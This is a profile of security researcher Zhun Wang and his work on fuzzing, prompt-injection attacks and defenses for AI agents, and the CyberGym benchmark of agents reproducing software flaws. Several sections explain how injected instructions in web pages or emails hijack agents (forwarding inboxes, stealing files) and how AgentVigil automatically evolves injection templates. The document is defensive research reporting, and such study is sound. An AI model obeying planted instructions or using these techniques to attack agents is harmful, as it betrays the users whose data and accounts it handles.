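# Zhun Wang: education, research and views of a UC Berkeley AI security researcher

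## From software testing at Tsinghua to a PhD at Berkeley

Zhun Wang researches the security of language models and AI agents. He is co-first author of CyberGym, a set of tests that measures how well AI agents find software flaws, and first-listed author of ExploitGym, which measures whether they can turn such flaws into working attacks. In August 2026 he was a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, according to *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), an article on the security news site Decipher. Before that he worked on software testing at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

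A few terms recur throughout his work. A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone could use to cause harm. Fuzzing is a way of finding such flaws by running a program on many generated inputs and checking for crashes, using a tool called a fuzzer. A proof of concept (PoC) is an input that triggers a vulnerability, showing that it exists. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to produce a real effect, such as reading a protected file or running an attacker's commands. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line, to carry out a task.

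### Tsinghua and Chao Zhang

In 2023, Wang was affiliated with Tsinghua's Institute for Network Science and Cyberspace and with Zhongguancun Lab. His senior co-author there was Chao Zhang, an associate professor who leads the VUL337 research group and coaches Blue-Lotus, a competitive hacking team.

According to his home page, *Chao Zhang (张超)*, Zhang was a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley from September 2013 to September 2016 under Dawn Song, the professor with whom Wang later worked. Zhang also captained CodeJitsu, a team in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that the US defense research agency DARPA held for systems that find, exploit and repair software flaws without human help. The team came first in defense in the 2015 qualifying round and second in exploitation in the 2016 final. Both of Wang's senior collaborators were therefore familiar with automated attack and defense years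 before language models could attempt it.

### AIFORE

The best-documented project from Wang's time at Tsinghua is a fuzzer called AIFORE. Shi, Wang and colleagues published it in *AIFORE* (2023) at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading academic security conference. Wang and Ji Shi were co-first authors, and the paper's slides list Wang as the presenter.

AIFORE addresses a weakness of plain fuzzing. Programs that read structured files usually reject malformed ones early, so random inputs seldom reach the deeper code. A fuzzer that knows where each field in a file begins and ends, and what it is for, can change one field at a time and get past the early checks. But a program may also accept files that break the official specification, and those are often the ones that cause trouble, so AIFORE works out the format from the program's own behavior.

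AIFORE starts with taint analysis, which labels every byte of an input file and follows the labels through the running program to see which instructions handle which bytes. Earlier tools grouped together the bytes that a single instruction handled. This often fails because one instruction inside a loop may read many fields in turn, which the tool then merges into one, and because an instruction can only take in a few bytes at a time, which splits a long field into pieces. AIFORE instead groups the bytes handled by each basic block, a run of instructions that the processor executes straight through with no branches. Shi and colleagues assumed that a program rarely handles parts of the same field in different blocks, since it needs the whole field to interpret it.

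The paper's running example is readelf, a tool that displays the contents of ELF files, the standard format for programs on Linux. Bytes 18 and 19 of an ELF file form one field that identifies the processor type. A general reading routine in readelf handles bytes 16 to 19 and 40 to 51, which on its own would suggest two long fields. Another block handles only bytes 18 and 19. AIFORE splits the ranges wherever any block's range begins or ends, so it divides bytes 16 to 19 into two fields of two bytes each and correctly identifies the processor field.

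A neural network then predicts what each field is for. Its input is a count of what the relevant blocks do: about 100 kinds of low-level operation, calls to common library functions, and the text patterns used for printing values. If a program compares a field with a limit and then passes it to a function that reserves memory, for instance, the field is probably a size. The network sorts fields into six types:

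- size, the length of some other part of the file
- enumeration, a value from a short fixed list
- magic number, a signature that identifies the kind of file
- string, a piece of text
- checksum, a value for detecting corrupted data
- offset, the position of another part of the file

Shi and colleagues trained it on 10,582 labeled fields from eight formats. Labeling took two to three hours of manual work per format.

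During fuzzing, AIFORE changes each field as a unit, in a way that suits its type, for example by trying unusual lengths in a size field. When an input reaches much more new code than usual, AIFORE treats it as a probable new variant of the format and analyzes it again. If progress stalls, it shifts effort to the variants it has changed least.

Shi and colleagues compared AIFORE with three other tools on eight formats, four of them from programs the network had not seen in training. They used a commercial file editor's templates as the correct answers, after correcting the templates by hand.

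| Tool | Accuracy on field boundaries | Accuracy on field types, unseen programs | Seconds to analyze a 695-byte GIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFORE | 84.06% | 84.26% | 24 |
| TIFF-fuzzer | 63.14% | not compared | 91 (boundaries only) |
| ProFuzzer | 36.27% | 56.60% | 84,123 |
| AFL-Analyze | 23.73% | 36.76% | 42 |

Accuracy varied considerably by file format. ProFuzzer failed to finish the Excel format within 24 hours, and its averages count that as zero. Over the seven formats it finished, its boundary accuracy was about 41%, still half of AIFORE's. TIFF-fuzzer came within about two percentage points of AIFORE on ELF and TIFF files and equaled it on WAV audio. Most of AIFORE's lead came from fonts, spreadsheets and images in other formats.

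The 84% figure is also on the high side for AIFORE. In a separate test on 13 formats, its boundary accuracy averaged 70% to 73%, depending on how the compiler had optimized the program. Results for the same format could differ greatly between the two tests. AIFORE scored about 89% on BMP images in one and 45% in the other, while on Excel files it did far better in the comparison with other tools. The choice of sample files evidently matters, and 84% is a poor guide to how AIFORE would do on a particular new format.

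Knowing the format helped the fuzzer reach more code, though the gain over the best rival was small. Shi and colleagues ran 24-hour tests on 15 programs and repeated them five times. On average, AIFORE reached 6% more basic blocks than ProFuzzer and 26% more than WEIZZ, another format-aware fuzzer. With field boundaries alone, it reached 9.3% more than AFL, the widely used fuzzer it was built on. Field types added 6.9% and the scheduling of effort added 8.8%. AIFORE can recognize checksums but can't correct them, so WEIZZ, which can repair them after changing the data they protect, did clearly better on PNG images.

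In seven-day runs, AIFORE found 34 bugs, including 20 that the other fuzzers missed. Vendors already knew about 18 of those 20. The team reported the other two, which were new and both in the Excel converter xls2csv. Format knowledge helped AIFORE find one of the 34 bugs, in the program sfinfo. WAV files contain an enumeration field that specifies how the audio is encoded, and one value made sfinfo miscalculate a length and write past the end of a block of memory. A fuzzer that flips bits at random is unlikely to produce that value, but AIFORE had identified the field as an enumeration and tried suitable values.

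AIFORE's dependence on program behavior also limits it. Readelf checks the four-byte signature of an ELF file one byte at a time, so AIFORE reports four fields where the specification has one. Shi and colleagues did not consider this a problem for fuzzing, which aims to test the program, not recover the specification. The prototype could not handle text formats, fields smaller than a byte or encrypted inputs, and it would have difficulty analyzing deliberately obfuscated programs.

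### Other early papers

Wang also co-authored Thunderkaller, a faster version of Syzkaller, Google's open-source fuzzer for operating system kernels. Yang Lan and colleagues presented it at the ASE software engineering conference in 2023. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls everything else on the machine, so flaws in it are especially serious. Syzkaller has uncovered thousands of bugs in the Linux kernel. It can also produce a small program that triggers a bug again, though *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) cautions that these programs do not always work reliably.

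Two other papers from 2023 concern blockchains. Weilin Li, Wang and colleagues studied attacks on decentralized finance (DeFi), financial services that run as programs, called smart contracts, on a blockchain. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, put the losses from DeFi attacks and accidents at no less than $3.24 billion over the four years to April 2022. In the other 2023 paper, Kaihua Qin and colleagues proposed a way to analyze the security of smart contracts using graphs of how they execute. It came out as a preprint in May 2023 and at the ISSTA software testing conference in 2025. Zhang and Song were both among its authors, and it is the earliest known paper to connect Wang with Song.

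An older paper is closer to Wang's later work on exploits. Zhang's publication list includes a December 2021 talk and a 2022 journal article on generating information leaks automatically, with 王准 (Wang Zhun) as third author. An information leak reveals the contents of a program's memory, which attackers often need to get around its defenses. The article's purpose was to evaluate such defenses.

### Berkeley and Dawn Song's group

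Wang has connected his move into AI with the time he applied for his PhD. "I remember when I applied for the PhD ChatGPT had just come out," he told Decipher, adding that the field had changed very quickly since. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Wang said his background was in cybersecurity and that he began researching AI after he joined Berkeley. AIFORE had already used a neural network as one component of a fuzzer, but at Berkeley he began testing AI systems themselves.

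Song is a professor of computer science who works on AI, computer security and decentralized systems such as blockchains. *Dawn Song*, a profile by MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, describes her as the most cited scholar in computer security and lists a MacArthur Fellowship among her awards. She also directs the Berkeley Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence, or Berkeley RDI, whose name reflects its interest in blockchains. Song and three of her co-authors on the smart-contract paper had listed the center as an affiliation in the 2022 survey by Zhou and colleagues. The center now also works on AI agents, and its researchers led the ExploitGym project.

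The group and the center overlap. Xuandong Zhao, who has written several papers with Wang, is a postdoctoral researcher with Song and belongs to both Berkeley RDI and BAIR, the university's AI research lab, according to MATS's *Xuandong Zhao*. A Zhun Wang sits on the student advisory council of ACTION, a research institute for AI in cybersecurity at UC Santa Barbara. ACTION's *Zhun Wang* has no biography, but this is probably the same person, because Song is one of the institute's lead investigators and Yujin Potter, a Berkeley postdoctoral researcher and another of Wang's co-authors, is on the same council.

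### Telling him apart from others of the same name

Several researchers publish as Zhun Wang, and the *Zhun Wang* page on dblp, a large computer science bibliography, appears to combine them. It lists a 2012 paper on routing in mobile networks, a 2021 paper on marketing electric power, and others on consumer credit and on recognizing people across camera images. None of these shares a co-author with the security papers.

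Co-authors are the best way to separate the records. Zhang co-wrote AIFORE, Thunderkaller and the DeFi paper. The smart-contract paper links this group to Berkeley, since its authors include Zhang and Weilin Li from the DeFi study as well as Song and Zhe Ye. Song and Ye also wrote a 2025 paper with Wang about attacks on AI agents, which is listed on his ACL Anthology author page, *Zhun Wang*. Chao Zhang is a common name too, but a conference profile, *Chao Zhang*, attributes the smart-contract paper to the Tsinghua professor. Wang's remark that he came to Berkeley from cybersecurity fits this sequence. This method would miss any paper he wrote with entirely different co-authors.

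Neither Wang's papers nor these directories list his degrees, when he was at Tsinghua or when he started at Berkeley, and web searches turn up no personal home page. His Tsinghua affiliation shows where he did the research on AIFORE, but not whether he was a student or a member of staff.

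## Experiments on the security of language models and agents

At Berkeley, Wang has mostly studied what can go wrong when language models can take actions. An agent with access to someone's email or bank account can do real damage if it misreads a web page, while a chatbot would only give a bad answer. Wang led one of the main papers on this and was a middle author on the others.

### Indirect prompt injection

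An indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. For example, someone could add a line to a recipe page asking AI assistants to write in rhyme. If a user then asks an agent to summarize the recipe and gets a poem, the injection has worked. The attacker needs access only to the page, not to the agent. The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the page as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and information. If the agent can send email, an attacker could use the same method to steal private files.

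Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and utility, which is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes. Many of the tests below use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates assistants for office work, team messaging, banking and travel. It pairs ordinary requests with attackers' goals and checks automatically what the agent did.

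### AgentVigil

In *AgentVigil* (2025), Wang, Siu and colleagues applied fuzzing to agents. Wang is the first of nine authors on the paper, which appeared in the Findings of EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. The team originally called the tool AgentFuzzer.

A conventional fuzzer such as AIFORE tracks which parts of a program each input reaches, so even a failed input provides useful information. AgentVigil assumes an attacker who can use the agent as any customer could and change outside material, such as a product review, but can't look inside the model. The only feedback from each attempt is whether the attack worked.

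AgentVigil starts with injection templates collected from earlier research and online sources, with blanks for details such as the attacker's goal. It then repeatedly picks a template, alters it, tests the new version on a set of tasks and scores the result. A helper model makes the alterations by shortening, expanding or rephrasing a template, combining two, or writing a new one in a similar style. The score is the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded, plus a bonus for success on tasks where earlier attempts had failed. The bonus serves the same purpose as code coverage in ordinary fuzzing, which is used to favor inputs that reach new code. When choosing what to alter next, AgentVigil favors templates with high scores but gives extra weight to those it has rarely tried, so that it doesn't keep altering only the ones that succeeded early.

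Wang and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo and on VWA-adv, a set of attacks on web agents that read text and images. The figures below are attack success rates.

| Test set | Model behind the agent | Benchmark's hand-written attacks | AgentVigil's starting templates | After ten rounds of fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | o3-mini | 38% | 63% | 71% |
| VWA-adv | GPT-4o | 36% | 54% | 70% |

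The starting templates account for 25 of the 33 percentage points gained on AgentDojo and 18 of the 34 on VWA-adv. They also helped the search, which stopped making progress after about four rounds when the team started from AgentDojo's own attacks instead.

The five best templates also worked on new tasks, where an attack counted as successful if any of the five succeeded. Their success rate was 65% on AgentDojo, against 34% for the hand-written attacks, and 59% against 44% on VWA-adv. They worked less well on other models. On new AgentDojo tasks, templates developed against o3-mini beat the hand-written attacks on GPT-4o-mini (43% to 28%) but did worse on GPT-4o (19% to 25%). Nearly all the AgentDojo attacks failed against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On VWA-adv, it was more vulnerable to the simple hand-written attacks than to AgentVigil's.

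Existing defenses helped, but none stopped the attacks completely. On AgentDojo, a detector cut AgentVigil's success rate from 71% to 25%, and repeating the user's request after every tool call cut it to 12%. On VWA-adv, defenses removed most of AgentVigil's advantage over the hand-written attacks. In a more realistic test on a local copy of a shopping site, a review posted from an ordinary customer account could send the agent to any web address the attacker chose.

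The models in these tests are now old, but attackers who revise their injections still do far better than those who don't. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven newer agents on 1,024 tasks, and fixed injections succeeded on at most 4% of them. When attackers had up to 64 attempts per task and revised them in response to the agent's behavior, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. Attacks that had to change something in an application, not just the agent's answer, succeeded less often, at 8% against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5.

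### Progent: limiting what an agent can do

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) accepted that an injection may fool an agent and tried to limit the damage. Wang is the third of seven authors. The first author, Tianneng Shi, is a different person from Ji Shi, who worked on AIFORE.

Progent sits between an agent and its tools and checks every tool call against a list of rules, called a policy. Each rule names a tool and allows or forbids certain uses of it, for example by allowing messages to one recipient only. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. After a block, the agent receives an error message and can carry on with the user's task.

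The right rules depend on the task, so a language model writes them from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list requires the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules that allow this and later restricts Slack messages to that account. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt.

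However, the model that revises the rules also reads those emails, so an injection might cause it to add a harmful permission. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one. A revision that allows only tool calls the old policy already allowed is a narrowing, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other revision is an expansion and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, does the comparison, so the wording of an email can't affect the result.

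With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another agent benchmark, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore depend on how well GPT-4o wrote the rules, because the guarantee gives no protection when every expansion is approved. The AgentDojo rate was 2.5% with the first policy and no revisions, and zero when a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, which suggests that such reviews would be manageable.

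Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading a travel agent to favor one hotel over another. Shi and colleagues excluded two such attacks from their AgentDojo tests. Progent also doesn't prevent an injection from making an agent's written answer misleading.

The team also tried three attacks designed to get around Progent, including one generated by AgentVigil, but these raised the success rate only slightly. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) ran an outside test of Progent in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, using Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, as both agent and rule writer. Progent reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack that presented the harmful action as already authorized did no better, at 2.6%. But its milder wording may have made the agent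 less likely to obey, so the low rate could be due to the weakness of the attack as much as to Progent. The researchers used a single hand-written attack and eight user tasks in each of three areas, and left stronger, automatically optimized attacks for later work.

Under the standard attack in that test, Progent lowered utility from 45.2% to 27.1% and made the agent use about 15 times as many model calls per task. The small model that wrote the rules may explain part of the lost utility, since Progent had little effect on utility with GPT-4o. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent.

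*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises a further concern, apparently about an earlier version of Progent, that malicious tool results could lead the update step to loosen the rules. The check for expansions addresses this only if whoever approves them rejects the harmful ones.

### PromptArmor: removing injected instructions

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), on which Wang is third of 16 authors, describes a defense meant to remove injections before the agent reads them. A second language model, the guard, checks incoming material for injections and copies out any it finds. Ordinary software then deletes that text and passes the rest to the agent. Because the guard's copy may differ from the original in spacing or punctuation, the software searches for the same words in the same order. The guard needs no special training and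 can be the same model as the agent.

Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on 629 combinations of user task and attacker's goal from AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. They tried four standard attacks on each combination and counted the attack as successful if any of the four worked. Without a defense, the attack success rate was 54.53%. It fell to zero with GPT-4.1 as the guard, 0.08% with o4-mini and 0.47% with GPT-4o. All three guards missed fewer than 1% of injections and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean inputs. Utility under attack rose from 64% to between 69% and 76%, because the agent no longer abandoned the user's task for the attacker's.

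Performance depends heavily on which model serves as the guard. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of injections until the team added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions. It then missed 16%, but wrongly flagged 11% of clean inputs. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model the team tried, wrongly flagged 63% of clean inputs without reasoning first, and missed 76% of injections when it reasoned before answering. Qwen3-32B did almost as well as GPT-4.1.

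PromptArmor also stopped nearly all attacks when the team ran AgentVigil directly against agents that used it; only 0.34% succeeded. Attacks succeeded more often in *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which tested PromptArmor on 13 sets of tasks such as answering questions and summarizing documents. The injections tried to insert advertisements, phishing links or false error messages. Two kinds of fixed attack succeeded 58% and 50% of the time against PromptArmor, compared with 72% and 56% without a defense. An adaptive attack succeeded 92% of the time.

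Differences between the two adaptive attacks may explain part of the gap. AgentVigil searches for templates that succeed across many tasks. The attack by Geng and colleagues rewrites the injection for each case, making it subtler if the defense detects it and more forceful if the model doesn't follow it. Their main tests also had a small model, Qwen3-4B, carry out the tasks, most of which involved no tools.

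PromptArmor did better on most of the agent benchmarks that Geng and colleagues tested with fixed attacks, but it sometimes greatly reduced utility.

| Test set | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, PromptArmor | Utility, no defense | Utility, PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 42% | 6% | 52% | 38% |
| AgentDyn | 40% | 1% | 56% | 6% |
| InjecAgent | 29% | 5% | not reported | not reported |
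| WASP (single web pages) | 37% | 37% | 62% | 62% |

PromptArmor also did not help when an attacker planted false information without any instructions. These attacks succeeded 82% of the time with it and 81% without it. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested PromptArmor on newly generated cases, where it cut attack success from 17.5% to 7.5% with little loss of utility, which was 90%. CaMeL, a defense that controls how an agent may use untrusted data, cut attack success to 2.5%, but its utility was only 27.5%. PromptArmor is therefore a useful filter against known attacks, but its near-zero attack success rates on AgentDojo do not reliably predict how it would perform against a determined attacker.

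### Defining an attack by its context

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, asked what counts as an attack. Wang is the fourth of seven authors. A common definition treats any instruction in external content as an injection. By that standard, "bake at 350°F" on a recipe page is an attack, even when the user has asked the agent to follow the recipe. A defense built on this definition must either block useful instructions or let harmful ones through. Actions pose the same problem, since deleting a file may be routine cleanup or sabotage, depending on who asked for it and why.

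The framework therefore judges each action by its context: the user's request, what the agent has done so far, its memory, the state of its surroundings, which sources the system has authenticated, and who may access what. An action is secure if it meets four conditions:

- Task alignment: the user's goal is permissible and the agent is still pursuing it.
- Action alignment: this particular action serves that goal.
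- Source authorization: the instructions behind the action come from an authenticated source, or the action serves the user's goal anyway.
- Data isolation: information goes only where permissions allow.

An indirect prompt injection occurs when an unauthenticated source causes an action that does not serve the user's goal. Emailing a customer list to a stranger would count as an injection under this definition, while following the baking instruction would not.

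In the formal version, the third condition, source authorization, adds nothing to the second, action alignment, although Siu and colleagues describe all four conditions as necessary. Action alignment requires every action to serve the user's goal, and any action that does so automatically satisfies source authorization. In one of their examples, text on a recipe site names the payment card that a shopping agent should use, and the agent obeys. They call this a violation, but because the payment serves the user's goal, their formula would count it as secure if the other conditions held.

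The framework is also a specification, not a working defense. It depends on being able to determine which input caused an action, where that input came from and whether the action serves the task. Tracing an action to its cause inside a language model is still an open problem. Siu and colleagues criticize PromptArmor and other filters for looking for suspicious text without establishing what caused the agent to act, which they see as an opening for attackers who adapt. Wang and two of his co-authors on the framework had also worked on PromptArmor.

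### Wider evaluations

Wang has also contributed to several broader tests of AI models. ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine learning papers, lists three:

- SecCodePLT (NeurIPS 2025) evaluates the security risks and capabilities of models that write code. Wang is second of ten authors.
- MMDT (ICLR 2025) evaluates the safety and trustworthiness of multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. He is seventh of 25.
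- VMDT (NeurIPS 2025) does the same kind of work for video models. He is second of 14.

He also co-authored PrivAgent and LLM-PBE, which test language models for leaks of private data. He is third of nine authors on a paper about how to keep image generators faithful to their prompts after removing unwanted content from what they had learned. He is also fifth of eight authors on COSMIC, which presents a way to find the pattern of internal activity that makes a language model refuse a request.

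### Recurring co-authors

Song is the last author, usually the senior researcher's position, on AgentVigil, Progent, PromptArmor, the security framework and all three benchmarks listed above. Wang's closest collaborators at Berkeley include Tianneng Shi and Jingxuan He. Shi was first author of both defenses and a co-author of AgentVigil, and Jingxuan He was second author of Progent and the framework. Both also worked with Wang on CyberGym. Xuandong Zhao, a postdoctoral researcher in Song's group, co-authored AgentVigil, PromptArmor and MMDT.

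Wenbo Guo and Yuzhou Nie are at UC Santa Barbara. Guo worked on AgentVigil, SecCodePLT and both defenses. His other projects include PatchPilot, an agent that repairs software, and MELON, another defense against prompt injection. Nie was first author of SecCodePLT and a co-author of AgentVigil. Guo and Nie have also used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, in joint work to find prompts that get around a model's safety training.

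Chenguang Wang worked with Zhun Wang on AgentVigil, COSMIC, VMDT and the framework paper, which together cover agent security, the inner workings of language models and the testing of video models. He was at Washington University in St. Louis when AgentVigil came out and had moved to UC Santa Cruz by the time of the framework paper. Vincent Siu, first author of COSMIC and the framework paper and second author of AgentVigil, made the same move.

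## Measuring whether AI agents can find software flaws: CyberGym

CyberGym measures how well AI agents can analyze flaws in real software. Zhun Wang and Tianneng Shi, equal first authors, introduced it with colleagues in the paper *CyberGym* in June 2025, and a revised version appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The project combines Wang's two fields, since the flaws come from fuzzing and AI agents have to reproduce them.

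Many earlier benchmarks used capture-the-flag challenges, small puzzles made for hacking competitions. Wang told Decipher that the team wanted "to provide some more realistic and challenging tasks for the agentic AI" and to learn how well agents could find and analyze real vulnerabilities. At 1,507 tasks, CyberGym is also much larger than NYU CTF (about 200) and Cybench (40), according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* by the security company depthfirst.

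### From a past flaw to a score

Each task is a past flaw found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes important open-source programs. When an input causes a crash, OSS-Fuzz reports the flaw to the developers and keeps trying the input on new versions until the crash stops. Wang and colleagues searched the last day's changes for the one that stopped the crash. This gave them the code just before and after the fix, along with a known PoC. They used GPT-4.1 to turn the developers' note on the fix into a short description of the flaw.

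The team discarded flaws with vague notes, fixes that dealt with several problems, duplicates, and PoCs that no longer worked. The remaining 1,507 flaws come from 188 projects. The median task has 387,491 lines of code and a 24-word description.

CyberGym has four difficulty levels, each of which gives the agent more information than the one before:

- Level 0: the code before the fix, with no hint about the flaw
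- Level 1: the description as well (this is the main test and the basis of the public leaderboard)
- Level 2: a crash report from the known PoC, showing which functions led to the crash
- Level 3: the fix itself and the repaired code

The agent's answer is a single input file. The agent can submit a file, see what the program does and try again. The programs contain sanitizers, built-in checks that detect memory errors and stop the program with a report. A file reproduces the flaw if it crashes the old version but not the fixed one. Testing the fixed version helps rule out crashes caused by unrelated flaws, which the fix would not have removed. At Level 1 the agent sees only the result from the old version, so it can mistake an unrelated crash for the right one and stop.

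In one task, the description named a function that reads MNG images, a format related to PNG. The flaw appeared when a part of the file called the LOOP chunk was shorter than five bytes. An agent using GPT-4.1 searched the code for the function and learned how the chunk was laid out. It also found a sample MNG file and installed a tool to view its raw bytes. It then built a file with a faulty LOOP chunk and a valid beginning, without which the program would have rejected the file. This caused no crash, so the agent added one zero byte and tried again. This time the program read past the end of a block of memory, and the sanitizer reported the error. The same file did not crash the fixed version, so the agent had solved the task.

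Fuzzers try enormous numbers of inputs, but the agents typically submitted only about ten per task. Wang and colleagues cite AIFORE among the fuzzers that struggle with constraints such as checksums. An agent can try to work out these constraints by reading the code.

### Scores from 2025 to 2026

A score depends on both the model and the agent framework, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues tested four frameworks and nine models on a budget of about $2 per task. The best combination, Claude 3.7 Sonnet running in a coding framework called OpenHands, reproduced 11.9% of the flaws. GPT-4.1 came second among the models with 9.4%. Three models trained specifically to fix ordinary bugs each reproduced less than 2%.

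GPT-4.1 had particular difficulty with long inputs. About two-thirds of the known PoCs are longer than 100 bytes, and it succeeded on those tasks less than 8% of the time. Nearly half of its runs ended without success near the 100-step limit.

The revised paper added newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 17.9% on the full benchmark, and GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a sample of 300 tasks. The abstract of the ICLR version of *CyberGym* rounds the best results to about 20%.

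Scores then rose quickly. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026, according to depthfirst. By mid-August the Chinese security company Sangfor led the leaderboard with 93.1%. Whitzard, an agent from Fudan University, was second with 91.2%, or 1,374 of the 1,507 tasks, as Jiang Qingling (江庆龄, 2026) reported in *复旦“白泽”跻身CyberGym榜单全球第二*. Later that month TrendAI announced a score of 97% for its system AESIR in a press release, LiveNews.co.nz's *TrendAI™ Ranks First on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark* (2026). China Mobile's agent TieYing came close to that in November with 96.35%, according to ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *How Did China Mobile's AI Agent Score on a Brutal Global Cybersecurity Benchmark?*

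### What drove the rise

Better models probably account for most of the increase in scores. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that tracks CyberGym results, reports that Mythos Preview had only one attempt at each task, so repeated attempts can't explain its score of 83.1%. Differences in framework and budget may still have helped.

The same model can score very differently in different frameworks. Wizwand's *Security Analysis on CyberGym*, a collection of results from February 2026, lists GPT-5 at 60.2% in the SageAgent framework and 39.4% in OpenHands, even though the model used a lower reasoning setting in SageAgent. Whitzard used only DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Jiang reports that Whitzard improved on DeepSeek's own result by 14.5%. DeepSeek's result was therefore about 77% if this means percentage points, or about 80% if it means a relative gain. Either way, the model could already solve most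 of the tasks without Fudan's framework.

Extra attempts also raise scores. The leaderboard counts a task as solved if any one attempt succeeds, according to the project's website, Wang, Shi and colleagues' *CyberGym*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 67% with more attempts, according to Song's 2025 talk, *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*. Wizwand lists what appears to be the same model at 28.9%.

Combining models has a similar effect, because different models solve different tasks. In the first version of the paper, the nine models together reproduced 18.6% of the flaws, compared with 11.9% for the best single model. AESIR uses seven models from four providers, so its 97% doesn't measure the performance of any one of them.

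At this level, small differences between systems mean little. depthfirst found that some failures came from the benchmark itself, for example when the description didn't match the fix. It argues that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than real skill. An audit by two of CyberGym's authors gives some support to this view. They checked 150 tasks that had passed the filters and found that six lacked the information needed to locate the flaw. At that rate, about 60 of the 1,507 tasks would have the same problem, more than the roughly 45 that AESIR failed.

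Level 1 is still useful for measuring how cheap this ability has become. For the entire benchmark, Whitzard's model calls cost less than 5,000 yuan, or around half a US dollar per task. In 2025, agents cost about $2 per task and solved roughly a tenth of the tasks. Level 0 remains available as a harder test, though most companies publish only Level 1 results.

### Memorization and other limits

All the flaws were already public, so a model's training data might have included them or their fixes. To check this, Wang and colleagues compared each model's success rates on flaws disclosed before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was about the same before the cutoff (11.9%) and after it (12.1%), while GPT-4.1's fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The team concluded that there was no strong evidence of memorization.

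The revised paper showed that the known PoCs were of similar length in both groups, which suggests that the later flaws were not much harder. This makes GPT-4.1's drop harder to dismiss, although there were fairly few later flaws. CyberGym's most recent flaws date from April 2025, so the test can't settle the question for models with later cutoffs, which have no unseen tasks for comparison.

CyberGym also covers only part of security work. Most of its tasks involve memory errors in C or C++ programs, and all of them come from fuzzing, which may find different flaws than a human reviewer would. It has no tasks on websites or mobile apps. Agents always have the source code, whereas a real attacker may have only the compiled program.

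### New flaws found along the way

In the first version of the study, 540 of the agents' files crashed even the fixed version of a program, and 32 of those still crashed the latest version. The team traced these 32 to nine distinct flaws. In a separate search, OpenHands with GPT-4.1 looked for any flaw in the latest code of 431 projects. It caused 16 crashes, which came from eight distinct flaws. Of the 17 flaws in total, 15 were zero-days, and the other two were publicly known but still unfixed.

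The revised paper reports 34 zero-days, nine from the benchmark runs and 25 from the open-ended search, which now included GPT-5. It also reports 18 incomplete fixes, where a developer's patch had not fully removed the flaw. The project's website lists 35 zero-days and 17 incomplete fixes. Both total 52, so the team may have classified one case differently.

One incomplete fix was in GDAL, a library for geographic data. Its developers needed three changes to repair one flaw, and agents working on the version with only the first change produced a file that crashed it in the same place. None of the incomplete fixes affected the latest releases.

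The zero-days show that agents can find flaws that fuzzing misses. Wang and colleagues report that those found in the benchmark runs had existed for an average of 969 days in projects that OSS-Fuzz tests continuously. But most of the 34 were probably not very dangerous. Thirteen were null pointer dereferences, in which a program tries to use an empty memory address, and 11 were stack overflows, in which the program runs out of space for nested operations. Both usually just crash the program. Only one flaw made a program write outside its allotted memory, which is often more useful to attackers.

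In the open-ended search, GPT-5 found 22 zero-days and GPT-4.1 found seven, with four in common. Wang and colleagues say that CyberGym scores correlate strongly with the ability to find new flaws, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for that. The team reported the flaws to the developers and withheld the PoCs until a fix was available or 90 days had passed.

### CyberGym-E2E: from finding a flaw to fixing it

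At Level 1, agents start with a description of the flaw and don't have to repair it. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), released in June 2026, requires agents to find the flaw without a description and then repair it. Wang is sixth of 16 authors. The benchmark has 920 tasks from 139 projects, again based on flaws that OSS-Fuzz found.

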